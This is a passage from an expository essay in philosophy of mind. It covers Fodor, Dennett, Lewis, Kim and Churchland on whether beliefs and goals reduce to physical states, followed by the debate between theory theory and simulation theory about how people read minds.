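Fodor reached a similar conclusion without relying on rationality. He started from the kind of reduction that Nagel described, in which bridge laws link two vocabularies. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a simple case from the kitchen. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with the compound NaHCO₃, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and then derive the cooks' rule from the laws of chemistry. In general, with S for the terms of the science being reduced and P for those of the more basic one:

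S₁ → S₂ (the law to be explained)
S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂ (the bridge laws)
P₁ → P₂ (the more basic law)

Here S₁ stands for mixing baking soda with something sour and S₂ for bubbling. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued that this pattern fails for most sciences other than physics. His subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's "Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis".

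Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, which is about payments. People can pay with strings of wampum, the shell beads that served as money in parts of North America, with dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. A physicist could describe each of these payments, but they share no physical property that distinguishes them from everything else. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that physically different things make up the same higher-level state in different cases. The bridge law for payments would have to read "something is a payment if and only if it is a handing over of shells of this shape, or a movement of paper of that kind, or…", and it would have to cover every form of money that people could ever invent. Fodor imagines an immortal "econophysicist" who completes the list when history is over, but even this list, though accurate, would not be a law.

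Gresham's law is an awkward example because, in the version Weber discussed, it depends on how much silver is in a coin, and a cheque contains none. But Fodor says any true generalisation from economics would do. We could also restate the law to say that people spend whichever of two kinds of money they value less, if both buy the same amount. The law would then apply to shells as well as silver, and the cases would have in common what people think of the money.

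Fodor distinguished two claims that reductionists tend to treat as one. Token physicalism is the claim that every event is a physical event. On this view, when a customer pays for bread, nothing happens beyond the movements of bodies and paper. Type physicalism is the claim that every kind of thing the sciences talk about is a physical kind. Fodor accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He thought that psychological kinds, too, are probably not physical kinds, because different nerve structures may do the same psychological job in two people, or in one person at different times, and a computer might do it with no nerve cells at all.

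Fodor acknowledged that this argument depends partly on what future research finds. In 1974 he wrote that there were firm data for only the roughest correspondences between psychological and neurological states. If physiologists found that everyone who believes the stove is empty is in the same brain state, his argument about human psychology would be much weaker, although the point about computers would still hold.

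A reductionist may ask why a long list joined by "or" should not count as a physical kind. Fodor replies that it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and that friction produces heat, but he does not think it is a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. That combined statement is true and follows from the two laws, but seeing it hold for a hundred plants would teach us nothing about whether rubbing sticks together produces heat. He admits that one could still call it a law, but one would then need a new account of what a scientific kind is.

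His account also explains why generalisations about people have exceptions when the laws of physics may have none. In the simple pattern above, if the bridge laws and the basic law hold without exception, the law derived from them must too. Now suppose that wanting a fire and believing that the stove is empty can take a hundred physical forms. In ninety-nine of them, the laws of physics lead to the man walking to the woodshed. In the hundredth, his blood sugar is so low that he faints instead. The rule that such people fetch wood then has an exception, although no law of physics has been broken and a physiologist can explain the faint. An economist or a psychologist could remove such exceptions by treating each physical form as a separate kind, but would then have to give up the general rule.

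Fodor thinks that we would need psychology even if brains were easy to observe, because neurology does not sort events into the groups that psychological generalisations are about. Reductionists tend to think instead that psychology exists because neurons are small and hidden in the skull, and that we could study brains in its place if they were on the outside. Fodor does not object to explaining each case by its parts. He thinks the point of reduction is to show by which physical mechanisms things come to obey the laws of the other sciences. A physiologist can explain how this woodcutter's belief moved this pair of legs, and her colleague can explain how a robot's circuits did the same, but neither explanation shows what the two cases have in common.

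Critics doubted that beliefs can cause anything if physical mechanisms do all the causing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this objection. In his reply, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics, and Loewer (2009) used that question as a title, *Why is there anything except physics*.

### Dennett: three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett approached beliefs through prediction. He distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do, and his standard example is a chess computer. Suppose it is the computer's turn, and a pawn is attacking its queen.

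From the physical stance, we would measure the electrical state of every component and use the laws of physics to calculate what the machine will do. This always works in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation before the end of the game.

From the design stance, we ignore the electronics, assume the machine works as its designers intended, and follow the program step by step until we reach a move. This takes much less work, but our prediction will be wrong if a chip overheats.

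From the intentional stance, we ignore the program as well. We treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are, and we ask what such a player would do. It will probably save its queen. Anyone who plays chess can make this prediction in a few seconds without knowing who wrote the program or what the machine is made of. The intentional stance is also the riskiest of the three, because the program may be bad or may have found a brilliant sacrifice. Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that it usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves.

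We predict one another in the same way. If somebody throws a brick at a man, we expect him to duck, without tracing the light from the brick to his eye or the signals from his eye to his muscles. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review of Dennett in the London Review of Books, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird says we adopt the intentional stance all the time because it works.

Dennett argued that someone without the intentional stance would miss something, however much physics they knew. Suppose the woodcutter promises to be at his sister's wedding on Saturday, and his neighbour predicts he will come. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would predict the same thing. But if a flood closed the road and the woodcutter went by train, the Martian would have to calculate again, while the neighbour's prediction would not change. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes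 Dennett as saying that such predictions would seem marvellous and inexplicable to an observer without this stance. The patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires persist through physical disturbances that might as well be random.

### When a pattern is real

Talking about beliefs may be convenient even if beliefs are a fiction, so Dennett had to explain whether they really exist. He used a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces a series of black bars. A program then degrades the picture by changing some of the dots at random.

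Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, it takes fewer bits to send the rule and a list of the mistakes. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits, and the rule itself is short. The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If the program changes each dot with a chance of one in four, even the best code needs about 730 bits on average, and at one in two there is no saving. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

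Two people can then find different real patterns in the same data. One may bet on a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other bets on a complicated pattern and makes few. If both win money in the long run, Dennett sees no reason to say that only one has found a real pattern.

He used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, to get from dots to chess players. The game is played on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. At every step, a square with exactly three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and all the others go off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid. Yet anyone who watches will soon start talking about things that are not in the rule, such as "gliders", groups of five squares that seem to crawl diagonally across the grid, although the squares themselves never move.

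One can in principle build a computer out of gliders and similar objects. A pattern that contains such a computer and can also copy itself would take about 10¹³ squares, which at one millimetre per square would fill a screen three kilometres wide. If the computer is playing chess, one can predict what the grid will look like after the next move either by applying the rule to trillions of squares, over and over, or by working out a good move for White. Nothing is hidden in this world and its physics is completely known, but someone who did not see that it contained a chess player would miss a far shorter way to predict it.

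Dennett concludes that beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are. Engineers use a chair's centre of gravity to predict correctly when the chair will tip over, even though it is not one of the chair's parts. He calls this view a mild realism. Others have since applied his idea more widely. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (Gładziejewski, 2025) discusses the self and ordinary objects in the same terms.

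### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

If having beliefs only means being predictable from the intentional stance, then very simple machines seem to have them. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room falls below 65 degrees. We could say it believes the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer and thinks closing the switch will help. Many philosophers took this as a sign that the theory was flawed.

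Dennett accepted that we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, and in his view the difference between a thermostat and a person, though very large, is one of degree. He imagined improving the device bit by bit, giving it eyes to see whether people are shivering, letting it find out the price of oil and gas, and having it order whichever is cheaper. Each addition ties its inner states to the world in more ways and makes it harder to describe what it does without mentioning rooms, fuel and cold. He thought that at no point in this process does a mere device suddenly turn into something with real beliefs.

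*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter rule, which it calls the unity condition. We are entitled to explain something by its beliefs and wants only if they unite a range of behaviour that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no one chemical explanation covers just these cases. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some. But the same mechanism, a temperature-sensitive part that closes a switch, explains everything the thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to the explanation.

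Dennett's test in "Real Patterns" gives nearly the same result. The description "It closes the switch below 65 degrees" is already so short that attributing beliefs to the thermostat compresses nothing. The chess player on the grid is different because the one rule that governs every square does not show what all the moves that save a queen have in common. So Dennett could have given the objectors most of what they wanted without drawing a sharp line. People now have much the same disagreement about language models, although nobody can describe a language model as briefly as a thermostat.

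### An inner cause, a functional state or a pattern

Dennett called Fodor an "industrial-strength" realist about beliefs, Davidson a regular one and himself a mild one.

They would disagree about what researchers might find in the woodcutter's head. For Fodor, a belief is a functional state, defined by the job it does and not by what it consists of. But something in the brain has to do that job. He thought that the brain contains something like sentences, in a "language of thought", and handles them by their form, as a calculator handles numerals. This is how he explained rationality. A machine built in the right way will tend to move from thoughts to other thoughts that follow from them, although each step is only a physical process. If researchers found nothing like these inner sentences, Fodor would have to conclude that the success of commonsense psychology had some other explanation.

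Dennett thought that such a discovery would change little. The order in people's behaviour may come from many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, just as a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an inner condition about which observers can only make good guesses. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on how people interpret us. Dennett's patterns are meant to fall between the two, because they are objectively there but we can see them only by treating the person as rational.

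Davidson is harder to place. He sounds like Fodor in holding that the woodcutter's noticing is an event in the brain that causes his legs to move, but like Dennett in holding that what the woodcutter believes depends on which interpretation makes the best overall sense of what he says and does. He also allowed that several interpretations might do this about equally well, with no objective grounds for choosing between them.

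The three differ most over the woodcutter who wants firewood but chops to win a bet. Davidson would say that the bet explains the chopping because it caused it, even if nobody ever finds out. Fodor could add that a psychologist might find out how, by discovering which of the man's inner states led to the movement. Dennett would ask which motive better predicts what the man does. If he puts down the axe as soon as the big log splits and leaves the basket empty, the bet is the better explanation. But suppose he had a heart attack at the first swing, and nothing he ever said or did favoured one motive over the other. Davidson and Fodor can still hold that one of the two motives caused the swing, but Dennett has no such inner fact to appeal to and may have to say that there is no answer.

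## The case for reducing or replacing beliefs and goals

Davidson, Fodor and Dennett kept beliefs and goals without reducing them. Reductionists such as David Lewis (1941–2001) and Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019) thought that a belief or goal is a physical state that scientists can identify. Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland (born 1942) thought that there are probably no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston.

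Reductionists and eliminativists are easy to confuse because both expect brain science to explain what people do, but they disagree about the neighbour who says that the woodcutter wants a fire. Reductionists think the neighbour is right and that a physiologist could tell him more about the state he is describing, while eliminativists think he is citing something that does not exist. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, called himself "a realist and a reductive materialist".

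### Defining a state by what it does

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained his method with a story in which a detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's partner, Y set a time bomb, and Z got a lead pipe from X. The guests have never heard these names before, but they can tell from the story that X is whoever did what X does in it, and likewise for Y and Z. If they then learn that Plum did what X does in the story, Peacock what Y does and Mustard what Z does, it follows that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

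Lewis thought that words such as "thirst" and "belief" work in the same way. Everybody knows a great many platitudes about what brings these states about and what they lead to. Taken together, the platitudes are like the detective's story, and each mental state is whatever plays its part in them. An argument for identifying a mental state M with a state N of the nerve cells then needs only two premises:

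1. M is the state that plays causal role R (by the definition of M).
2. N is the state that plays causal role R (as physiologists have discovered).
3. Therefore, M is N.

Lewis avoids Davidson's objection that no belief leads to behaviour on its own by defining all the mental states at once, as the detective introduces his three suspects together. Without using any mental words, he defines them as the states that are related, in the ways the platitudes describe, to one another, to what happens to the body and to how the body moves.

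The platitudes don't all have to be true. If the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17, and Peacock actually went at 11:37, she is still Y, because she fits the rest of the story. But if nobody comes close to fitting it, there is no Y.

Lewis thought his method also supplied the laws that Hempel wanted. In Lewis's view, Louis XIV expected a civil war only if he was in a state that plays the role of such a belief, and a state plays that role only if laws connect it to behaviour. A historian who mentions Louis's belief therefore implies that such laws exist, even if she never states them. The laws may be probabilistic.

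### Thirst in three steps

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, divides a functional reduction into three steps. His example is the gene. Biologists first defined a gene as whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring, then discovered that DNA does this, and then worked out how. A simplified reduction of thirst would go as follows:

1. Define the state by its causes and effects. Thirst is the state that a lack of water brings about, and that makes an animal look for water and drink.
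2. Find what plays this role in the animal in question. In humans, certain cells deep in the brain do much of the work.
3. Explain how they do it. When the blood becomes too salty, it draws water out of these cells. They shrink and fire faster, and their signals reach other parts of the brain that control the search for water and drinking.

Suppose a woman who has been working in a hot field walks to the well. Her neighbour explains this by her thirst and her belief that there is water in the well. A physiologist says that sweating has made her blood saltier, which makes certain brain cells fire faster, and that this activity, together with other states of her brain, moves her legs. If the reduction succeeds, the neighbour's word "thirst" and the physiologist's description of the cells refer to the same state. But nobody has got much beyond the first step in reducing the woman's belief about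 the well.

Nagel's form of reduction would link thirst to the cells by a bridge law. Kim objected that such a law itself needs explaining, because it leaves open why these cells produce thirst and not hunger when they fire. Even someone who thinks that God made mind and body run in parallel without ever interacting could accept the law. The functional definition explains the link, because to be thirsty is to be in a state with these causes and effects, and in humans the firing of these cells is that state.

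A definition also lets us predict more than a bridge law does. If biologists know only that thirst has accompanied a certain kind of neural firing in the animals they have studied, they can expect the same in similar animals. With the definition, they could examine the nervous system of a newly discovered species, find which of its states makes it look for water when dehydrated, and conclude that it gets thirsty.

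This reduction may still leave out what thirst feels like. Kim suspected that feelings cannot be defined by their causes and effects, but he thought that reasoning and the use of information to guide behaviour can be. He wrote that engineers have arguably built machines that do some of this reasoning and information use, but that nobody knows how to begin designing a machine that feels anything. The reduction may therefore work for thirst as a goal, which explains the walk to the well, but fail for thirst as a sensation.

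### A separate reduction for each kind of system

Fodor argued that psychology cannot be reduced because physically different states can do the same psychological job. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the premise for the sake of argument but not the conclusion. If pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, we can reduce it separately for each. Each reduction can hold in both directions, so that a human, for example, is in pain if and only if she is in the human state. If a species is too varied for a single reduction, we can reduce pain for a narrower type of nervous system.

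Kim supports this with the example of an engineer who wants to build a robot that looks for a socket whenever its battery is low. She must give the robot some physical state that is present when it needs power and absent when it does not. Otherwise she could not control when it searches. The state may be a voltage in one robot and the position of a spring in another, but each robot has one. If a single robot has two alternative mechanisms for the job, the state is having either one active.

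Lewis also allowed the state to differ between species, or even between people. But he wanted to allow that a person could be in pain even if his own state lacked the usual causes and effects. The blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) describes his solution for a "madman" who feels pain for unusual reasons and reacts to it in unusual ways. The madman is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population, normally his own species. Similarly, a man whose thirst cells fire when he hears music, and make him hum, would be thirsty because the same kind of cells make other people drink. Oddly, this means that whether he is thirsty depends partly on other people's brains.

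Separate reductions also leave it unclear what humans and octopuses have in common when both are in pain. Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011), in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, object that "pain in humans" and "pain in octopuses" become two unrelated subjects, and that pain in general is no longer a subject for science. Kim largely conceded this. He argued that if the physical states differ, they have different causal powers, so no scientific law can cover them all. We may keep the word "pain" because it is useful, but it does not pick out a single scientific property. His reduction therefore eliminates pain as a general kind, although each human pain remains real.

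In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects the claim that such kinds are unfit for science. One reason to doubt the claim is that states can differ in many of their effects and still share the ones that matter. Whatever physical state thirst is in a camel or a crow, it makes the animal look for water, so an ecologist can predict that both will gather at the last pool in a drought. Kim's point is stronger when applied to discoveries that go beyond a kind's definition. If doctors find that old people feel thirst less strongly than young people, that gives us little reason to expect the same of old crows. Esfeld and his colleagues propose dividing each general kind into functional sub-types that match the physical ones, so scientists could keep both the general kind and the detailed reductions.

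### If the firing cells suffice, what does thirst do?

Kim's best-known argument against Fodor's position is the exclusion argument. His 1999 version is directed at emergentists, who hold that complex systems have new properties that nobody could predict or explain from their parts. But he thought that philosophers who call the mind physical and irreducible are emergentists under another name. Applied to the woman at the well, the argument has five premises:

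1. Her thirst is distinct from the firing of her cells and from every other physical state.
2. She is thirsty because those cells are firing, and their firing guarantees that she is thirsty at that moment.
3. Her thirst makes her legs move.
4. The firing of the cells, in the same circumstances, is already enough to make her legs move.
5. If one thing is enough to bring about an effect, a distinct second thing is not also its cause, except in rare cases such as two marksmen hitting the same man at once.

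The fourth premise follows from the second and third if a cause suffices for its effect by a law of nature. The firing guarantees the thirst, and the thirst guarantees the movement, so the firing guarantees the movement. But then, by the fifth premise, the thirst is not a cause, which contradicts the third. We have to give up at least one of the five.

Kim holds that the firing underlies the thirst and is present at the same time. He therefore rejects the reply that the firing first causes the thirst, which then causes the movement. Saying that the thirst causes only another mental state, such as a decision to go to the well, does not avoid the problem either. That decision also depends on the brain, so the thirst can produce it only by producing the right brain state. Similarly, a sculptor can make a block of marble beautiful only by changing its shape.

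Kim wants to give up the first premise. If the woman's thirst on this occasion is the firing of her cells, the two are not competing causes. Her thirst has all the causal powers of the firing, so it does move her legs. Kim is therefore defending the neighbour's explanation. On his view, her thirst would cause nothing if it were something more than the state of her cells.

The argument threatens only properties that are supposed to be something over and above a thing's parts and their arrangement. One might object that if physical causes leave thirst with no effects of its own, the same may be true of cells, given their molecules, and of molecules, given their atoms. Kim can answer with the example of a vase that weighs one kilogram. If it falls out of a window, it strikes the pavement with a force that no single part of it could exert, because no part weighs a kilogram. A large thing can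 therefore have causal powers that its parts lack and still be entirely physical.

### Causes that make a difference

The main reply to Kim starts from a different idea of causation, called interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail. On this account, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The change has to be an intervention, meaning that it affects the second thing only through the first. To find out whether a switch controls a lamp, we flip the switch and leave the plug and the bulb alone.

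Suppose that a hundred slightly different patterns of firing would each count as thirst, and that the woman's cells are now in pattern 37. If we changed it to pattern 38, she would still be thirsty and still walk to the well. If we had given her enough water an hour earlier, she would not be thirsty and would stay in the field. Her thirst makes the difference to whether she goes, not which of the hundred patterns she is in. But the particular pattern may explain why her first step came exactly 412 milliseconds after she looked up. So there can be causes at several levels, and which one to cite depends on the effect we want to explain.

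Kim thought his conclusion also followed if a cause is a condition without which the effect would not have occurred. The example of the hundred patterns seems to count against this, because without pattern 37, the woman would probably have been in one of the other ninety-nine and still gone to the well.

A follower of Kim may object that nobody can intervene on thirst alone, because every change in thirst is also a change in the cells. When medical researchers test whether exercise lowers blood pressure, they must make sure that the people who exercise do not also eat less salt. By the same standard, we should hold the cells fixed while we change the thirst, which is impossible. Interventionists answer that the demand makes no sense here, because thirst and the cells cannot vary separately, as salt and exercise can. This is a good answer, but it brings them closer to Kim, because the less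 thirst and the state of the cells resemble two separate things, the less reason there is to insist on the first premise of his argument.

The remaining dispute is about what we want from a cause. If a cause has to produce its effect, as a push moves a cart, one full set of causes seems to be enough. If it has to make a difference, "she was thirsty" can be a better answer than a complete description of her cells, even if her thirst involves nothing beyond what those cells contain. Interventions also clarify what it means to say that the woodcutter is chopping for the bet. He would stop if his brother called off the bet, but he would carry on if somebody filled the stove.

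### Could there be no beliefs at all?

All these philosophers assume that people have beliefs and goals. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that commonsense psychology is a theory, and probably one so bad that brain science will replace it rather than reduce it. "Propositional attitudes" are states such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. According to the philosopher William Lycan, Churchland and a few others have endorsed as a good bet the claim that no creature ever had such a state, but nobody has accepted it without qualification.

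Churchland compares the laws of commonsense psychology with those of physics. In physics, if a body has mass m and a force f acts on it, it accelerates at f/m, whatever the numbers m and f are. In commonsense psychology, if someone fears that p, he wants p not to be the case, whatever statement p stands for. If he wants p, believes that doing q will bring it about, and can do q, then he does q, unless he has conflicting desires or prefers another way. These laws state relations between statements as physical laws state relations between numbers. If they form a theory, the theory could be false, and Churchland gives three reasons to suspect that it is:

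- It explains very little about mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence, or how someone catches a ball on the run. It also cannot explain how babies learn, if it describes learning as storing statements, because babies first have to learn to handle statements.
- It has hardly improved since the time of Sophocles, and we apply it to less than people once did. They used to explain the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury.
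- It does not fit in with the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience support one another, but beliefs and desires have no place in that network so far.

When chemists found that burning things take up oxygen, they stopped believing that phlogiston exists, rather than reducing it to something else. Churchland imagines a future neuroscience that describes a brain's state as a shape in a space of four or five dimensions. Like a shadow of that shape, a sentence would carry some information about it but leave out most of what governs behaviour. He admits that these speculations lack substance, and says he wants only to show that we can conceive of doing without beliefs.

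Churchland also thinks that defining mental states by their roles makes it too easy to save a bad theory. Alchemists believed that a spirit called mercury makes metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemistry came along, an alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, that many different materials can be in it, and that chemists therefore cannot reduce or replace it. This is a fair warning to Fodor, but it applies less to Lewis, who accepts that nothing may fill a given role. He says that if the platitudes about the mind are mostly false, mental terms name nothing. He and Churchland differ over how much of this everyday account of the mind is true, so reduction and elimination are two ends of a scale, with many degrees of correction in between.

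### The replies from success and from self-refutation

Commonsense psychology predicts a great deal. If two strangers agree by letter to meet under a station clock in three weeks, usually both will be there. No neuroscientist could predict this from their brains. Esfeld and his colleagues mention the general argument that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true, and they apply it to both commonsense psychology and genetics.

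Churchland grants that people predict one another "with a facility and success that is remarkable". But alchemists could also do useful things with metals, and he thinks they owed this more to their training than to their theory. The comparison is weak, because the prediction about the station clock depends on what the strangers believe and want. If one of them learns that the clock has been moved to the other entrance, we expect him to go there. A defender can also say that much of what Churchland lists, such as sleep and catching balls, is outside the theory's subject, and that we do not reject a good account of the tides because it fails to explain earthquakes. Churchland's third reason is more serious, but it shows only that nobody has reduced beliefs yet.

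Others deny that commonsense psychology is mainly a theory. Andrews (2009), in *Telling Stories Without Words*, points out that Lewis and Churchland both rely on the covering-law model of explanation, and that people explain one another for many reasons besides finding the truth, such as satisfying their curiosity, impressing an audience or condemning what somebody did. People might therefore go on talking about beliefs even if Churchland is right, but this does not show that the beliefs exist. Some explanations also do aim at the truth, as when a jury asks whether a man meant to kill his wife.

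Another popular objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. It holds that a statement means something only if it expresses a belief, so anyone who says that there are no beliefs is either wrong or making meaningless noises. Churchland replies that this assumes the theory of meaning he rejects, and he borrows a parallel from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. Someone in the seventeenth century might have argued that a man who denies that vital spirit exists must have none himself, so he must be dead, and we can ignore what he says. The parallel shows that the objection begs the question. But chemists and biologists eventually explained what makes a body alive without vital spirit, while Churchland has no comparable account of what people do when they assert something or give evidence for it. Until somebody provides one, it is hard to say what accepting his conclusion would mean.

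### Organised parts

Biologists and neuroscientists often explain a phenomenon by looking for the mechanism that produces it, an approach that fits neither Nagel's derivations nor Churchland's replacement. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a paper on explaining neural networks, Rabiza (2024) summarises the philosophical account of this approach. A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce the phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, researchers divide it into smaller tasks (decomposition) and find out which part performs each task (localisation). They may then recombine the parts in a model to see whether it behaves like the real thing.

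A thirsty person usually stops drinking before most of the water has reached her blood, so the return of her blood to normal cannot be what stops her. Researchers can therefore divide the control of drinking into at least three tasks: detecting the shortage, starting the search for water, and stopping in time. The salt-sensitive cells detect the shortage, and signals triggered in the mouth, throat and gut before the water reaches the blood help her stop in time. If a model with these parts stops drinking when people do, that is some evidence that researchers have identified the right parts.

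This is a reductive explanation of drinking. Each part may itself be a mechanism with smaller parts. As with the stroke of the axe, researchers stop at whatever their field takes as given.

But the higher level is still needed, partly because the parts work only in a certain arrangement. If the salt-sensitive cells were connected to the muscles for shivering, the same firing would make a dehydrated animal shiver. Researchers also need to know what the whole does before they can say what its parts are. The cells take up sugar, give off heat and press against their neighbours, and we can tell which of these activities belong to the mechanism of drinking only by asking which help the animal replace lost water.

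Kim could accept all this, because an arrangement of cells is as physical as a vase. A mechanist can accept that thirst is nothing more than organised parts at work, and need only claim that we would explain the woman's behaviour less well if we stopped mentioning it. If someone calls out that the well is dry, she will turn round and walk to the river. Her salt-sensitive cells keep firing, so how they work does not explain why she turned. To explain that, we also need to know what she now believes about the well, and physiologists do not yet have an account of the parts that make up such a belief.

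## Whether people read minds by a separate ability, and how well

When the thirsty woman turns away from the well and heads for the river, her neighbour can tell at once that she now thinks the well is dry, although he knows nothing about her brain cells. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people do this, and psychologists have measured how often people get it right. If people learn about minds in a way they could never use on a gas or a burst pipe, that would lend some support to Dilthey and Collingwood, who thought that explaining a person is a different task from explaining physical things.

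### A theory of minds or a mind as a model

*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) uses the example of a waterslide to explain two accounts of how people understand one another. Suppose a spiral slide ends a foot above the pool, and someone has to predict where an inner tube will land. She can work it out from her beliefs about moving objects. Or, if she has an accurate small copy of the slide, she can send a small ring down it and see where it lands, without any beliefs about momentum.

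On the first account, the theory theory, people apply a theory of minds. They build it in childhood from observation, reasoning and what adults tell them, and it contains generalisations such as "people who look into a box know what is in it". On the other account, simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model, so they don't have to build one. The neighbour imagines being thirsty and hearing that the well is dry, makes a decision, and then attributes it to the woman instead of acting on it.

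Simulation theory revives an idea of the German philosopher Theodor Lipps. Mill's followers thought that we infer other people's feelings by analogy. When I cry out, it is because I am in pain, so when you cry out in the same way, you probably are too. In 1907 Lipps objected that this inference takes for granted what it is supposed to explain. If I know anger only as my own, I need some way to think of anger that is not mine before I can infer yours. He suggested that we imitate others inwardly. When we see an angry face, we tend slightly to make the same face, and this makes us see the anger in it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lipps never explained why this is more than projecting our own feelings onto other people.

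In *Second Thoughts on Simulation* (1995), the philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols called theory and simulation the only two plausible accounts of how people predict one another's behaviour, and treated them as mutually exclusive. Many researchers now think that people use both. Others reject both. *Simulation trouble* argues that simulation can't be our usual way of understanding others, partly because it does not explain how I can attribute to you a state different from my own. Some philosophers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Max Scheler think that we often simply see that someone is angry, just as we see that a tomato is red.

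If the theory theory is right, the neighbour's method resembles the plumber's, since both apply generalisations to a case, as Hempel said. If simulation theory is right, the neighbour does something he could not do with a pipe. Even then, the difference would be smaller than it sounds, since engineers also test a model bridge in a wind tunnel when the equations are too hard to solve. But a person who simulates someone else serves as the model himself, and doesn't need to know how the model works.

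### Which beliefs bear on a decision

Karsten Stueber's argument, which came up earlier as a reply to Hempel, is the main philosophical reason to think that we need perspective-taking. Suppose Anna turns down a better-paid job in another town. She believes that rents are higher there, that her father is ill, that the town has a cathedral, that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, and thousands of other things. To explain her decision, we have to know which of these beliefs gave her a reason to refuse. Her father's illness is a reason to stay unless he lives in the other town. The cathedral seems irrelevant, but it could matter if she restores stained glass.

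Each of these exceptions has further exceptions, and philosophers call the difficulty of writing rules for them the frame problem. Yet people cope with it when they make their own decisions, and Stueber thinks we can recognise Anna's reasons only by applying the same practical ability to her thoughts.

We may use rules even if nobody can state them. People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and a theory theorist can say that we also have a theory of relevance that we can't put into words. Stueber's argument is also weaker as an account of how we find out someone's reasons, because Anna can tell us that she refused because of her father, and then we don't have to pick out that belief from thousands of others. We still have to see why a father's illness would count against moving, and we plausibly do this by thinking it through for ourselves. This is close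 to Dray's claim that we understand an action only when we see how the agent's reasons supported it.

Sometimes we can't take another person's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of school shooters. Even when we know their motives from a manifesto, we may be unable to see how these could be reasons for killing children. We then fall back on a more detached explanation, for example that people sometimes do such things when they are isolated or depressed. So if Stueber is right, perspective-taking may fail for the people whose actions most need explaining.

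### Errors in one direction

A slightly inaccurate copy of the waterslide should produce predictions that miss on either side of the right place. The inner tube actually flies straight ahead as it falls, but when people draw its path, many make it keep curving in the direction of the slide, and almost nobody draws a curve the other way. Errors that lie almost all on one side suggest that people are applying a false belief about motion. Saxe argues that people's errors about minds follow the same pattern, so people must be applying a theory there too.

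Her best example is an experiment by Ted Ruffman (1996) with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watched somebody move a bead, under cover, from the round dish into a bag. The child knew the bead was green, but the adult did not. When the experimenter asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red, and none said yellow. A child who simulated the adult correctly would have said that the adult did not know, and one who forgot to set aside her own knowledge would have said green. "Red" makes sense if the children were using a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

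Younger children seem to have other false rules. In an experiment by Burr and Hofer (2002), one puppet could look at two cups of water but not touch them, and another wore a blindfold but could feel them. Three-year-olds did no better than chance when asked whether looking or feeling is the better way to tell warm water from cold. They could try both themselves, so they had the experience needed to answer by simulation.

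Adults also make systematic errors about what others think. Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked husbands and wives separately how often each was responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how they thought the other would answer. The spouses tended to take as much blame for the bad events as credit for the good ones. But each expected the other to claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad ones. Students who had never met the couples expected an even stronger bias.

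In other cases we expect people to behave better or more sensibly than they do. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter ordered 40 participants to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this, and 26 of them went on to the strongest. Fourteen Yale students who had read a detailed description of the experiment predicted that at most 3 people in 100 would do so. Saxe thinks such results would not surprise us if we could simulate others accurately.

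Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, reply that the students were simulating under the wrong conditions. The students were sitting calmly with a description, with nobody in authority giving them orders, so they didn't imagine the pressure that made Milgram's participants obey. If this explanation is right, the errors should go in one direction, since people who leave out the pressure will always expect too little obedience.

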